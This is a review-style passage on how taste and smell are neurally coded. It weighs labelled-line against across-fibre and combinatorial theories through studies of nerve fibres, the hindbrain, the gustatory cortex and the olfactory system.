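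Gymnemic acid, a plant extract, blocks sweetness in people and chimpanzees. After Hellekant's team applied it to chimpanzees' tongues, six sweet fibres almost stopped responding to sweeteners, while two bitter and five salt fibres were unaffected. The chimpanzees also liked most of the sweeteners less.

Hellekant concludes that these results satisfy the intervention criterion and support labelled lines, but an across-fibre theory makes the same predictions. After miraculin, acid excites both sour and sweet fibres, so the whole pattern resembles that of acid mixed with sugar. Hellekant's own analysis of marmoset fibres shows this. He arranged the stimuli so that those with more similar patterns across the fibres were closer together, and miraculin moved the acids towards the sweeteners. Gymnemic acid stops sweeteners from activating their receptor, so sweetness should disappear whatever code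 the fibres use. Both substances alter transduction, but the theories differ only about what happens after it. To distinguish the theories, an experiment would have to drive the sweet fibres while changing the activity of the others, and test whether the taste stayed sweet.

For each substance tested in marmosets, Hellekant subtracted the total response of the bitter fibres from that of the sweet fibres. The difference correlated strongly with how much the animals preferred each substance (0.85, where 1 is a perfect match in rank). The decision to drink therefore seems to depend on the balance between the two classes of fibre, though each class may still have a fixed label.

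Experiments on mice also raise a problem for the across-fibre theory. *Taste Perception* (Bradbury, 2004) describes work by Charles Zuker, Nicholas Ryba and colleagues on mice that lacked the enzyme PLCβ2 and did not respond to sweet, bitter or umami. When the researchers restored the enzyme only in cells with bitter receptors, only the response to bitter returned. They also gave sweet receptor cells an engineered receptor for a synthetic chemical that mice normally ignore, and the mice became attracted to it. By 2004, some experts considered the matter settled for the early stages of taste, and one regarded the across-fibre theory as a historical footnote.

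These results are strong evidence that the receptor cells are specialised and that activating sweet cells is enough to attract a mouse. But they don't show whether the nerve fibres are dedicated to sweetness, because the synthetic chemical would excite the same fibres that sugar excites in either case.

A later experiment altered the wiring between receptor cells and fibres. Receptor cells live only days or weeks, so fibres must repeatedly connect to suitable new ones, guided by certain molecules. By changing these molecules, researchers produced mice whose sweet neurons responded to bitter chemicals, or whose bitter neurons responded to sweet ones. The Zuker Lab says this proved that taste is organised in labelled lines. The result is good evidence that the connections are specific, since changing a guidance molecule would have little effect if fibres connected to receptor cells at random.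 But a fibre with specific connections can still respond to several tastes if its receptor cells do, or if it receives some input from other types of cell.

### Two studies of the same ganglion

In 2015, two groups published large studies of the geniculate ganglion, which contains the neurons that supply the front of the tongue and the palate. Both used anaesthetised mice whose neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when the neuron is active, so they could observe many neurons at once instead of one fibre at a time.

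In *The neural representation of taste quality at the periphery*, Barretto, Gillis-Smith and colleagues classified 971 neurons by their responses to sweet, bitter, sour, salty and umami stimuli. Of these, 661 (68 per cent) responded to only one quality. Among the rest, the largest group (125 neurons) responded to both bitter and sour.

Barretto and colleagues tested whether these bitter-sour neurons received input from both bitter and sour receptor cells. When they prevented the sour cells from sending signals, the neurons that responded only to sour disappeared, but the bitter-sour neurons still responded to both stimuli. When they inactivated the bitter cells with a chemical, the bitter-sour neurons stopped responding to either stimulus. The acid must therefore have excited these neurons by activating bitter cells. Barretto and colleagues concluded that most neurons receive input from a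 single type of receptor cell and that labelled lines carry most taste information.

This explains the mixed responses in terms of wiring, but the signal is still ambiguous, because a bitter-sour neuron is active whether the mouse has tasted quinine or acid. So either the mouse tastes acid as partly bitter, as the labelled-line view implies, or its brain identifies acid by comparing this neuron's activity with that of others.

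Wu, Dvoryanchikov and colleagues (2015), in *Breadth of tuning in taste afferent neurons varies with stimulus strength*, came to the opposite conclusion. At low concentrations, 72 per cent of 101 neurons responded to a single quality. At higher concentrations, in another sample of 155, only 49 per cent did. They also measured the breadth of each neuron's tuning as

*H* = −*K* Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of the neuron's total response that taste *i* evokes and *K* is a constant that makes the maximum 1. A neuron that responds to one taste scores 0, one that responds equally to two of the five scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1. The average rose from 0.12 at the low concentrations to 0.23 at the higher ones.

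The samples contained different neurons, so Wu and colleagues also tested the same neurons at low and high concentrations. Of the 41 that responded at both, 35 became more broadly tuned and only six responded to the same stimuli. Sugar tastes sweet whether it is weak or strong, and a neuron that signals only sweetness should not start responding to salt or acid at higher concentrations. Wu and colleagues concluded that patterns across neurons encode taste.

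Wu and colleagues found no sign of separate lines for dilute and concentrated salt. Mice like dilute salt but avoid concentrated salt, and other researchers had proposed that a dedicated line signals the former while the lines for bitter and sour signal the latter. The 35 salt-sensitive neurons that Wu and colleagues examined varied continuously in sensitivity across a wide range, rather than forming two groups.

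Kinnamon and Finger (2019) point out in *Recent advances in taste transduction and signaling* that the two studies differ less in their data than in their conclusions. In Barretto and colleagues' full sample, 68 per cent of neurons responded to a single taste quality, close to the 72 per cent that Wu and colleagues found at low concentrations. The main figure in Barretto and colleagues' article shows a slightly higher share, 73 per cent, because it leaves out every response profile that made up less than 1 per cent of the sample. This removed 67 neurons, all of which responded to more than one taste.

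Concentration might explain the remaining difference, but the sources do not agree about which study used stronger stimuli. Kinnamon and Finger describe Barretto and colleagues' concentrations as relatively low, while Wu and colleagues describe them as equal to or higher than their own middle range. Each description is right for some of the tastes:

| Stimulus | Barretto and colleagues | Wu and colleagues, low | Wu and colleagues, middle |
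|---|---|---|---|
| Sucrose (sweet) | 300 mM | 100 mM | 300 mM |
| Table salt | 60 mM | 60 mM | 250 mM |
| Citric acid (sour) | 50 mM | 3 mM | 10 mM |
| Quinine (bitter) | 5 mM | 0 or 0.1 mM | 0.3 mM |
| Glutamate (umami) | 50 mM | 60 mM | 100 mM |

Barretto and colleagues used weak salt and glutamate but very strong acid and quinine. The studies also differed in how long each stimulus lasted, how fast it flowed over the tongue and, possibly, the strain of mouse. Wu and colleagues suggest that the stimuli in Barretto and colleagues' study may not have reached all of the tongue and palate at full strength, which would have made neurons seem more selective than they are.

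### Reading the fibres at different concentrations

An invented example shows why concentration matters. Suppose the brain receives two taste fibres, and each stimulus evokes the following numbers of spikes:

| Stimulus | Fibre 1 | Fibre 2 | Fibre 1 ÷ fibre 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Salt | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Strong sugar | 40 | 20 | 2 |

Fibre 1 responds best to sugar and fibre 2 to salt. One possible decoder treats fibre 2 as a labelled line and reports salt when that fibre fires more than 15 spikes. It identifies ordinary sugar and salt correctly but mistakes strong sugar for salt. Salt and strong sugar both evoke 20 spikes in fibre 2, so no threshold on that fibre can separate them. A decoder that divides fibre 1's spike count by fibre 2's, and reports sugar when the ratio is above 1, identifies all three stimuli correctly.

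The ratio can be ambiguous too. If responses simply add, a mixture of fairly strong sugar and weak salt could produce the same counts as strong sugar alone, 40 spikes in fibre 1 and 20 in fibre 2. To tell them apart, the brain would need more fibres with different tuning, and it has them.

Each fibre in the example keeps the same best stimulus, so a researcher could reasonably sort the two into a sugar class and a salt class. The brain would still have to compare their responses. Kinnamon and Finger conclude the same about real taste fibres, which they liken to the cones of the eye.

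Broader tuning at high concentrations therefore rules out strict labelled lines if the additional responses are large enough to matter, but the most active class could still suppress the others and determine the taste. Such a system would use both labels and comparisons between fibres. Broader tuning doesn't necessarily make tastes harder to distinguish. Wu and colleagues cite behavioural experiments in which animals discriminated between taste qualities better at higher concentrations.

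Comparing activity across classes of fibre requires neurons that receive signals from more than one class. Wu and colleagues note that hindbrain neurons respond to more taste qualities than the fibres do, which suggests that signals converge there. But it is not clear that all lines mix in the brainstem. Hellekant cites a group of neurons that responds selectively to sweet, while *Recent advances in the characterization of genetically defined neurons* cites another study in which the same group responded to several tastes.

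### How the choice of stimuli affects the classes

Hellekant criticised Pfaffmann for using stimuli that suited people rather than cats. But Hellekant's own laboratory chose most of its stimuli for how they taste to humans, so a cluster that matches a human taste quality may partly reflect that choice. When the laboratory studied cows and pigs, it found signs of clusters unrelated to any human taste quality.

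Huang and Krimm (2026), in *Narrowly and Broadly Tuned Peripheral Gustatory Neurons Cooperate*, tested the effect of the stimulus set. They recorded from 280 neurons in the mouse geniculate ganglion at moderate concentrations. Of these, 47 per cent responded to only one of five stimuli and 53 per cent responded to more. Cluster analysis gave five groups. It gave six for the 150 neurons also tested with ammonium chloride and sodium acetate, because ammonium chloride formed a new group while sodium acetate joined table salt. The five clusters are therefore weak evidence for five natural types of neuron, since adding a stimulus can produce a sixth.

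The share of neurons that respond to only one taste quality also depends on which stimuli are tested. A neuron that responds only to table salt in a set of five stimuli may also respond to ammonium chloride, but an experimenter who never tests ammonium chloride will count the neuron as selective.

Huang and Krimm think that the fibres mainly divide stimuli into three behavioural categories. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the neurons' responses differ most. When they plotted the stimuli along two of these directions, sucrose and umami, which mice like, fell close together. So did bitter, sour and ammonium chloride, which mice avoid, while the two sodium salts formed a third group. But those two directions captured about 62 per cent of the variation, and the rest may separate bitter from sour. Cluster analysis of the same recordings did separate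 them. The three categories plausibly describe what matters most to a mouse, but the nerve also carries the finer distinctions.

About 40 per cent of the neurons responded to stimuli from more than one category, and Huang and Krimm suggest that these neurons have a different role from the rest. When they mixed citric acid with sucrose, the neurons' response was smaller than the sum of their responses to each alone. This shortfall was much larger in the 19 neurons that responded to both ingredients than in the 82 that responded to only one. It persisted with weaker sucrose, so it probably didn't arise just because the neurons had reached their maximum firing rate. The shortfall was also smaller in mice that lacked the receptor cells for sweet, bitter and umami, which suggests that it depends on a fibre receiving input from more than one type of receptor cell.

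Barretto and colleagues had found that a mixture evoked roughly the sum of the responses to its ingredients, as expected if each taste had its own line. The two results may be compatible, because few of the neurons they tested responded to both ingredients (three of 113 for bitter and sweet). If broadly tuned neurons signal that several tastes are present, rather than identifying one, the nerve could carry labelled lines for some purposes and patterns for others.

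The imaging studies cannot show whether spike timing also matters, because the fluorescence rises and falls too slowly to resolve individual spikes. Lemon and Katz (2007), in *The neural processing of taste*, point to growing evidence that the timing of neural activity carries information about taste, as does which neurons are active. The *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* considers a code based on patterns of spikes over time the most likely for taste, partly because electrical stimulation of whole populations of neurons can apparently imitate a chemical stimulus. However, Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which electrical pulses to a single human taste bud evoked a sweet taste that stayed the same when the pulse rate changed. The experimenters varied only the rate, so the pattern of the pulses over time might still have affected the taste.

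## How taste is represented in the brain

Taste fibres end in the nucleus of the solitary tract, a column of neurons in the hindbrain. In rodents the signal then passes through the parabrachial nucleus, also in the brainstem, and the thalamus to the gustatory cortex in the insula. Another branch runs from the parabrachial nucleus to the amygdala and hypothalamus. In primates the main route skips the parabrachial nucleus and goes straight to the thalamus. Di Lorenzo (2021), in *Neural Coding of Food Is a Multisensory, Sensorimotor Function*, describes the system as a set of interacting loops, because the later stations send many signals back to the earlier ones. Neurons at any of these stations could combine signals that the fibres had kept apart, so the brain might not preserve labelled lines even if the nerve has them.

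### Bitter neurons in the hindbrain

Lemon and Katz describe a study of the hindbrain relay in which the neurons that responded best to bitter chemicals responded just as strongly to moderate concentrations of table salt. Rats like moderate salt but avoid quinine, which is bitter, and in conditioning experiments they do not generalise from one to the other. This is evidence against these neurons being a labelled line for bitterness, because such a line should make salt taste partly like quinine. Rats' brains must therefore use other neurons as well to tell the two apart. A later study found hindbrain neurons selective for bitter, but most received their input from the back of the tongue, and this input seems to matter more for mouth reflexes than for identifying a taste.

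Rats can recognise a taste and respond to it in less than a second, but many experimenters have counted spikes over five or ten seconds. When one group counted only the spikes in the first second, every neuron's firing rate varied so much from trial to trial that its responses to different tastes overlapped, and the rate did not reliably identify the taste. Comparing several neurons worked better, because each taste produced its own pattern of which neurons fired faster than others. Lemon and Katz point out that nobody knows whether the brain makes this comparison.

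Genetic methods have revived the case for labelled lines in the hindbrain. One group proposed that neurons containing the signalling molecule somatostatin respond specifically to bitter stimuli. *Somatostatin neurons in the rostral nucleus of the solitary tract* (Kalyanasundar, Klimovich and Travers, 2026) tested this in mice whose somatostatin neurons contained a channel that opens in blue light. Of 31 taste neurons, 14 fired reliably within about five milliseconds of each flash, so they were presumably somatostatin neurons. Eight of the 14 responded best to bitter stimuli, and the other six to sweet, umami or sour. Two of the remaining 17 neurons also responded best to bitter.

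The sample is small, and Kalyanasundar and colleagues used strong stimuli to reveal everything a neuron could respond to. Taste neurons in the ganglion respond more broadly to stronger stimuli, so weaker stimuli might have made the somatostatin neurons look more selective. But the somatostatin neurons also differ in how they affect other cells. Of 1,150 examined, about 61 per cent carried a marker of inhibitory neurons and 36 per cent a marker of excitatory ones.

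Suppressing the somatostatin neurons with a drug made mice lick more of the two strongest quinine solutions, as expected if these neurons form a bitter line. But the mice also licked more sucrose at low and middle concentrations, which a bitter line wouldn't explain. Kalyanasundar and colleagues suggest that some inhibitory somatostatin neurons normally restrain cells that respond to sucrose, but they didn't suppress the inhibitory and excitatory somatostatin neurons separately, and the sucrose result comes from only five mice. The group that proposed the bitter line had killed the somatostatin neurons and found that mice licked more quinine but didn't change their licking of a sweetener, which was tested at only one concentration. Both groups found a strong preference for bitter in these neurons, so the remaining doubt is about whether they signal only bitter.

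### Spike timing in the brainstem

Suppose a hindbrain neuron fires 12 spikes in the two seconds after either salt or acid reaches the tongue. Its spike count cannot distinguish the two tastes, but its spike timing can if nine of the spikes come in the first half-second after salt and only three after acid. According to Di Lorenzo, several studies in anaesthetised rats found neurons whose spike timing distinguished tastes that evoked similar firing rates. Other studies found that timing helps distinguish concentrations, mixtures and different chemicals with the same taste quality. Timing also contributes to taste coding in awake rats, according to recordings from the hindbrain and the parabrachial nucleus.

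Some researchers doubt that taste uses a temporal code because rodents can sometimes recognise a taste in about 200 milliseconds. Lemon and Katz reply that such speed is a problem for every theory, since a taste neuron has time for only a few spikes, which are poor evidence about both timing and which neurons are most active. Many responses to taste take much longer, so the brain could use timing for some judgements and not others.

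These recordings show that an experimenter could decode taste from timing, but testing whether the animal does so requires an intervention. Researchers usually deliver electrical pulses to the brain in the pattern that a taste would evoke, then observe whether the animal behaves as if it had tasted something. Lemon and Katz cite studies showing that animals can make taste judgements from temporal patterns alone. A pattern copied from quinine might differ from one copied from sucrose in its total number of pulses, or in how strongly it excites the surrounding tissue, so the experiment also needs a control in which the same pulses are rearranged in time. If they lose their effect, timing must be responsible. Even this would show only that the brain can use such a pattern, since electrical pulses make many neurons fire together in a way that food may never do.

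In awake animals, licking makes it harder to tell how much of the information in spike timing comes from taste. Di Lorenzo's laboratory found brainstem neurons whose firing rises and falls with each lick, others that fire more when a bout of licking begins, and others that fire less while the animal licks. Many of these neurons have no obvious response to taste, yet their firing carries information about which taste is present. One explanation is that rats lick different liquids differently, so a neuron that tracked only the tongue's movement would still distinguish them. Di Lorenzo regards movement as part of the code, because animals get information about food by licking it. Licking can't explain the results from anaesthetised rats, so some of the information in spike timing must come from the taste itself.

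### Hot spots in the cortex

In *A Gustotopic Map of Taste Qualities in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen, Gabito and colleagues (2011) proposed that the cortex represents different tastes in separate places. They used two-photon calcium imaging, which detects active neurons by their fluorescence. Popular Science (2011) reports that the team placed droplets on the tongues of sedated mice and found clusters of neurons for sweet, bitter, salty and umami, with space between the clusters. Senior author Charles Zuker described the map in FoodNavigator's *Study maps how tastes are coded in brain* (2011) as further evidence that the taste system uses labelled lines.

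The taste map showed no cluster for sour. According to io9's *A taste map of the brain*, the sour cluster may lie elsewhere in the brain, or acids may confuse the result by also activating pain pathways.

Alfredo Fontanini's laboratory at Stony Brook University later imaged the same cortex in awake, behaving mice. Akst's *Neurons for Taste Loosely Distributed in Mouse Gustatory Cortex* reports that the neurons that responded to sucrose, salt, citric acid, quinine and water were scattered rather than clustered in separate spots. The introduction to *Two neuronal groups for NaCl with differential taste response properties* lists two other research groups that found no taste map in the cortex and several that found one. Most taste neurons in the cortex of awake rodents also respond to more than one taste quality, according to the review *Cortical Hub for Flavor Sensation in Rodents*.

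Sedation is an obvious possible explanation for the difference. An awake mouse moves its tongue, feels the liquid and decides whether to swallow, and these activities could excite cortical neurons that stay silent under sedation. Looking for hot spots also makes it easy to overlook neurons scattered between the places where one response is most common. A later article from Zuker's laboratory, Jin (2021), defines the bitter field as an area that responds "preferentially" to bitter. This is a weaker claim than saying the area responds only to bitter, and it would allow many neurons there to respond to something else.

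A scattered arrangement might also make taste less vulnerable to brain damage. A scientist quoted by Brookshire in *A taste map in the brain* points out that an animal could in theory lose half of its taste cortex and still perceive sweetness. But animals have survived with orderly maps in vision and touch, so this advantage gives little reason to expect scattering in taste.

### Stimulating the sweet and bitter fields

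Peng, Gillis-Smith and colleagues in Zuker's laboratory then tested the map by making neurons in the sweet or bitter field sensitive to light and activating them with a laser (*Sweet and bitter taste in the brain of awake behaving animals*, 2015). According to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), thirsty mice drinking plain water stopped, choked and pawed at their mouths when the laser activated the bitter field, but kept drinking when it activated the sweet field.

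Peng and colleagues also put mice in an arena with two chambers and switched on the laser only when a mouse entered one of them. Mice came to prefer that chamber when the light activated the sweet field and to avoid it when the light activated the bitter field. In drinking tasks, the laser could override a real taste of the opposite kind. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Scientists Turn Tastes On and Off*, the team trained mice to report whether a liquid was sweet or bitter, and the mice reported the laser's effects just as they reported real tastes. The team also silenced the fields, which the university describes as turning the tastes off.

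General excitement cannot explain these effects, because stimulating two nearby patches of cortex produced opposite behaviour. But *The Insula and Taste Learning* suggests that the laser may have reached areas that encode how pleasant something is, or that control the gut and other organs. Mice paw at their mouths when something tastes unpleasant, and they might do the same if the laser evoked disgust without any particular flavour. The reporting task is better evidence that the laser evoked a taste, but a mouse can tell sweet from bitter based only on whether it likes the liquid. A harder test would require the mouse to distinguish bitterness evoked by the laser from the taste of an unpleasantly strong acid.

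*Satb2 neurons in the parabrachial nucleus mediate taste perception* reports that activating one genetic type of neuron in a brainstem relay made mice lick more of a saccharin solution and prefer water that came with stimulation, but did not change their licking of quinine. These results could mean that the stimulation produced a sweet taste, or that it made the liquid seem better in general.

Even if Peng and colleagues did evoke real tastes, bitter and sweet neurons could still be intermixed, as Fontanini's recordings suggest. For example, two patches of cortex might each have 100 neurons. In patch A, 30 neurons respond to bitter and 20 to sweet, while in patch B the numbers are reversed. The rest respond to neither. Someone recording from these neurons would correctly conclude that both kinds are scattered throughout both patches. A laser aimed at patch A would activate all of its neurons,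 including ten more bitter neurons than sweet ones. If later stages of processing compare the totals, the mouse will reject the water.

The patches might also differ in their connections. Jin traced the axons of neurons in the bitter field, looking for routes by which bitterness could suppress the appeal of something sweet, and examined their connections with the amygdala. If neurons in one patch send more output to areas that drive rejection, stimulating that patch will cause rejection whatever mixture of tastes its neurons respond to. Stimulation shows the effect of a neuron's firing, but finding out which tastes make it fire requires recording. So the laser experiments are good evidence that different parts of the taste cortex have different effects on behaviour, but weak evidence that each taste has its own territory.

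### Taste patterns in the human cortex

In *Distinct representations of basic taste qualities in human gustatory cortex*, Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues (2019) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to look for a taste map in people. fMRI detects changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons. Twenty people tasted sour, sweet, bitter and salty liquids of similar perceived strength and rated how pleasant and how unpleasant each was.

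No voxel in the insula responded significantly more to one taste than to another across the group, and the voxels that each taste activated varied from person to person. Chikazoe and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the pattern of activity within small spheres of 33 voxels. The classifier could distinguish all four tastes from patterns in the front and middle parts of the insula. Two trials evoked more similar patterns when the taste was the same, but similar pleasantness ratings made no significant difference. The patterns therefore seem to represent the taste itself, not only how much the person liked it.

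A second experiment used a stronger scanner and 11 new participants, who tasted two sweet substances (glucose and sucralose) and two bitter ones (catechin and magnesium chloride). Within one person, voxels that responded to one sweet substance also tended to respond to the other, but not to the bitter ones. The two members of each pair are chemically different, so the cortex seems to group them by taste. But when Chikazoe and colleagues chose each person's voxels using the other participants' data, this selectivity disappeared. Each person may have their own arrangement of sweet and bitter patches, much as each blowfly had its own codebook for the same neuron.

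Chikazoe and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't distinguish labelled lines from combinatorial codes. A voxel would respond differently to sweet and bitter if its neurons were broadly tuned, but also if each neuron responded to only one taste and slightly more of them responded to sweet than to bitter.

### From identity to palatability

Cortical neurons also change what they signal during a single response. For about the first 250 milliseconds after experimenters squirt a liquid into a rodent's mouth, activity in the gustatory cortex indicates only that something has arrived. From about 250 to 750 milliseconds it indicates which taste is present, and after that it increasingly reflects palatability, or how acceptable the liquid is. The same neuron can take part in more than one phase, so the meaning of its spikes depends on how long after the liquid's arrival they occur.

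The timing of the phases varies between trials. Di Lorenzo describes analyses in which a population of cortical neurons moves through a sequence of states, each a particular combination of firing rates. The order of the states depends on the taste and stays the same from trial to trial, but their durations differ. If the population switches abruptly after 600 milliseconds in one trial and after 1,000 in the next, averaging the trials will make the change look gradual.

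Silencing experiments suggest that these changes affect behaviour. In *Impact of precisely-timed inhibition of gustatory cortex on taste behavior*, experimenters gave rats sucrose and quinine, silenced cortical neurons with light for half a second or 2.5 seconds, and recorded jaw muscle activity to detect mouth movements. The effect of silencing depended on the neurons' state in that trial. Silencing the cortex during the palatability phase can delay a rat's rejection of an unpleasant taste, but the rat still rejects it, so either the cortex recovers in time or other parts of the brain can also trigger the movement.

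Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Linear and categorical coding units in the mouse gustatory cortex*, studied a similar progression in a task that requires a decision. Thirteen mice tasted mixtures of sucrose and salt, waited about three seconds, and licked one spout if the mixture was mostly sucrose and another if it was mostly salt. Among 626 cortical neurons, the researchers looked for three types:

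- Linear neurons fired in proportion to the amount of sucrose or salt in the mixture.
- Step-perception neurons changed their firing abruptly at the halfway point, according to which ingredient was stronger.
- Step-choice neurons changed according to which spout the mouse was about to lick.

The mice's mistakes made it possible to tell step-perception neurons from step-choice neurons. When a mouse tasted mostly sucrose but licked the salt spout, a step-perception neuron fired as it did for sucrose, while a step-choice neuron fired as it did before any lick of the salt spout.

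| Neurons that fitted a type | First half-second of tasting | Last half-second before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 31 | 22 |
| Step-perception | 10 | 12 |
| Step-choice | 0 | 25 |
| All three types | 41 of 626 | 59 of 626 |

The shift from stimulus to choice came mostly from different neurons becoming active, since 77 per cent of the early linear neurons no longer fitted any type by the end. But fewer than 10 per cent of neurons fitted a type in either period, and Lang and colleagues wanted to know whether such small groups mattered. They couldn't silence these groups in a mouse, because no known gene or connection marks a neuron as linear or step-choice.

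Lang and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks, in which units feed signals back to one another, so that activity can develop after the input has arrived. They built one network for each of the 23 recording sessions. About 17 per cent of the units in each network had to reproduce the activity of the recorded neurons, while the rest could take on any activity that helped the network make the right choice. All three types appeared among both the constrained and the free units. The researchers then reran the networks with chosen units held at zero. Accuracy fell when they silenced any of the three types, but did not change significantly when they silenced all the units that fitted none of them, which made up 57 per cent of the total.

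This shows that the number of units in a group is a poor measure of its importance, but it is less clear that each type has its own role. A unit counted as linear, for example, if it fitted that pattern at any point in the trial, so one unit could belong to several types. The three groups contain 885, 987 and 943 units, a total of 2,815, but only 1,589 different units fitted any type. Removing one type must therefore have removed many members of the others. A further test reduced this problem by silencing units only near the beginning or the end of the trial. Silencing linear units at the beginning lowered accuracy, as did silencing either kind of step unit at the end.

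Removing the other units did no harm, but only 9 per cent of them responded differently to different mixtures, so most had little to contribute to a choice between sucrose and salt. Lang and colleagues suggest that neurons that respond like these units may matter in other tasks or serve as a reserve for learning. The networks show only what is sufficient to imitate the recordings and perform the task, and a mouse's cortex might depend on its neurons differently.

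### How an aversion changes the pattern

Learning can change whether an animal accepts a taste without changing the chemical on its tongue, so experimenters can use it to separate a taste's identity from its palatability. In *Neural coding in gustatory cortex reflects consumption decisions*, Raymond, Chapman and colleagues (2026) let eight mice drink lithium chloride, which tastes like table salt to mice but makes them ill. Seven control mice drank table salt. The experimenters imaged the gustatory cortex through miniature microscopes on the animals' heads and followed the same neurons over several days.

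The mice that had been ill now avoided table salt, but the share of neurons that responded to it did not change significantly. Neither did the strength of the responses or how broadly the neurons were tuned. Learning changed which neurons responded to salt, so measuring only the amount of activity would have missed its effect. Neurons that had responded best to salt almost stopped responding to it. Neurons that had responded best to quinine began to respond to salt too, while their response to quinine stayed about the same.

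In the representational geometry of the mice that had been ill, the pattern for salt moved away from the patterns for the tastes they still accepted and towards the pattern for strong quinine. Raymond and colleagues also trained a classifier on activity from before the illness and tested it on activity after it. The classifier identified salt correctly in 40 per cent of trials in control mice but only 13 per cent in mice that had been ill, where it often mistook salt for quinine or acid. In four mice that then drank salt repeatedly without becoming ill, the aversion faded and the pattern moved back.

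This is difficult to reconcile with cortical neurons that always signal one taste quality. If the quinine neurons were a labelled line for bitterness, salt would have to taste bitter to a mouse that had learned to avoid it. The neurons could still have a fixed label if it is something like "reject", and Raymond and colleagues conclude that the cortex mainly represents palatability. But their method favours that conclusion, because they measured peak fluorescence during five seconds of licking. The phase that signals taste identity lasts about half a second and ends within the first second, so the longer phase that follows would tend to mask any identity signal.

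Licking could also explain part of the result, since mice lick less of what they dislike. Raymond and colleagues found almost no relation between the number of licks and the average strength of the response. This rules out a simple increase in activity with licking, but licking could still change which neurons are active. The slow signals also contained some information about taste identity. A classifier trained and tested on data from all the days identified the taste more often than one trained on shuffled labels. It was still wrong more than half the time, compared with 28 or 29 per cent of the time when it had to predict only whether the mice would drink a lot or a little.

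The human results seem to conflict with the mouse results, because patterns in the insula depended on the taste but not detectably on how much people liked it. Differences between the tasks may explain part of this conflict. Chikazoe and colleagues told their volunteers to swallow every liquid, so the volunteers didn't have to decide whether to drink, whereas the mice could stop licking whenever they wanted.

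## How smell is coded without a fixed map

Researchers dispute whether each of the roughly five taste qualities has its own nerve fibres. Smell has to distinguish thousands of airborne chemicals, called odorants, and no animal has a separate type of receptor for each one. The first stage of smell therefore has to use a combinatorial code, in which the combination of active receptors identifies the odorant. The cortex is more puzzling, because the neurons that respond to an odour there are scattered, and in mice their responses change almost completely within about a month.

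### From the nose to the cortex

Odour molecules bind to receptor proteins on sensory neurons in the lining of the nose. Each neuron usually makes only one type of odour receptor. Neurons with the same receptor type are spread across the lining, but their axons converge on the same few glomeruli in the olfactory bulb, at the front of the brain. A glomerulus is a small round cluster of connections that collects signals from one receptor type.

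Inside the glomerulus, the sensory axons excite mitral and tufted cells, which carry the bulb's output. Inhibitory neurons called granule cells link mitral cells from different glomeruli, so activity in one glomerulus can reduce the output of another. The mitral and tufted cells send axons to several areas, including the piriform cortex, the largest part of the primary olfactory cortex. The sorting by receptor type ends there, because axons from each glomerulus spread across the whole piriform cortex and each piriform neuron can combine input from several glomeruli.

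The neurobiologist Kevin Franks points out in The Transmitter's *Double-duty neurons in primary olfactory cortex* that the piriform cortex is only two synapses from the odours it decodes, whereas a cell two synapses from a photon is still in the retina.

### How combinations of receptors identify odours

To find out which receptors detect which odorants, researchers exposed single sensory neurons to chemically related odorants and identified the receptor genes in the neurons that responded. Each receptor type recognised several odorants, each odorant activated several receptor types, and different odorants activated different combinations.

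According to *Wider Than the Sky* (Barwich, Firestein and Dietrich, 2025), the same type of smell receptor may respond to different chemical features in different odorants, such as a particular group of atoms in one and the size of a ring in another. The brain therefore gets little information from one receptor's activity until it compares that activity with that of the other receptors.

Combinations greatly increase the number of odours that a set of receptors can signal. With three receptor types, each either active or silent, there are 2³ − 1 = 7 patterns in which at least one type is active. Three labelled lines could name only three odours. With *n* types there are 2ⁿ − 1 patterns, which is already 1,023 for ten types. Even if every odorant activated exactly three types out of 400, the number of possible combinations would be

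(400 × 399 × 398) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 10,586,800.

This doesn't mean that people can distinguish ten million odours. Noise makes similar patterns hard to tell apart, and many patterns may not correspond to any real chemical.

Combinations of active receptors are also ambiguous. If odorant A activates receptor types 1 and 2, and odorant B activates types 2 and 3, a mixture of A and B would activate all three types, but so might a single odorant C. *Understanding Categorical Learning in Neural Circuits Through the Primary Olfactory Cortex* notes that receptor activity can't reliably reveal whether a stimulus was a mixture or a single kind of molecule. Real mixtures are more complicated because one odorant can stop a receptor from responding to another.

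Concentration causes the same problem in smell as in taste. An odorant's concentration can affect which receptor types respond, so the brain must either treat several patterns as the same odour or perceive different odours. Some odorants do smell different at higher concentrations.

### Flies, mice and people

Flies, mice and people all sort olfactory signals by receptor type, but the number of types varies greatly between species. Estimates for mice include about 1,100 in a preprint by Barwich and colleagues, about 1,300 in Beiersdorfer, Rothermel and Lohr (2024, *Human olfaction*), and 1,500 in *Understanding Categorical Learning in Neural Circuits Through the Primary Olfactory Cortex*.

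| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odour receptor types | About 60 | 1,100–1,500 | 350–400 |
| Glomeruli | About 50 | About 1,800 | More than 5,500 |
| Glomeruli per receptor type | About 1 | 1 to 2 | 14 to 16 |

People have far fewer receptor types than mice but about three times as many glomeruli. Barwich and colleagues suggest that the additional glomeruli may represent odours in more detail. But if 15 glomeruli all receive signals from the same receptor type, the extra ones add no new information about the odorant. They might average out noise or send the same signal to different places.

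The next stage in the fly is the mushroom body, whose neurons are called Kenyon cells. In 2013, Sophie Caron and colleagues traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells and found that each received signals from a different and apparently random combination of glomeruli. A Kenyon cell with random inputs can't have an inborn meaning such as "ripe fruit", so later neurons must learn what its activity means.

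Insect odour receptors belong to a different protein family from mammalian ones. Flies and mice therefore use a similar coding scheme with different components, which is better evidence for a general rule than a similarity between two mammals would be. The rule might be that an animal with too few receptor types for all the odours it meets should mix the receptors' signals widely and learn what the resulting patterns mean.

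### Shared relations among scattered cells

In 2009, Dan Stettler and Richard Axel reported that each odorant activates its own set of neurons spread across the piriform cortex. Unlike neurons in the visual cortex that respond to neighbouring points in space, piriform neurons that respond to chemically similar odorants are not grouped together. If inputs connect to piriform neurons at random, the neurons that respond to lemon in one mouse have no counterparts in another.

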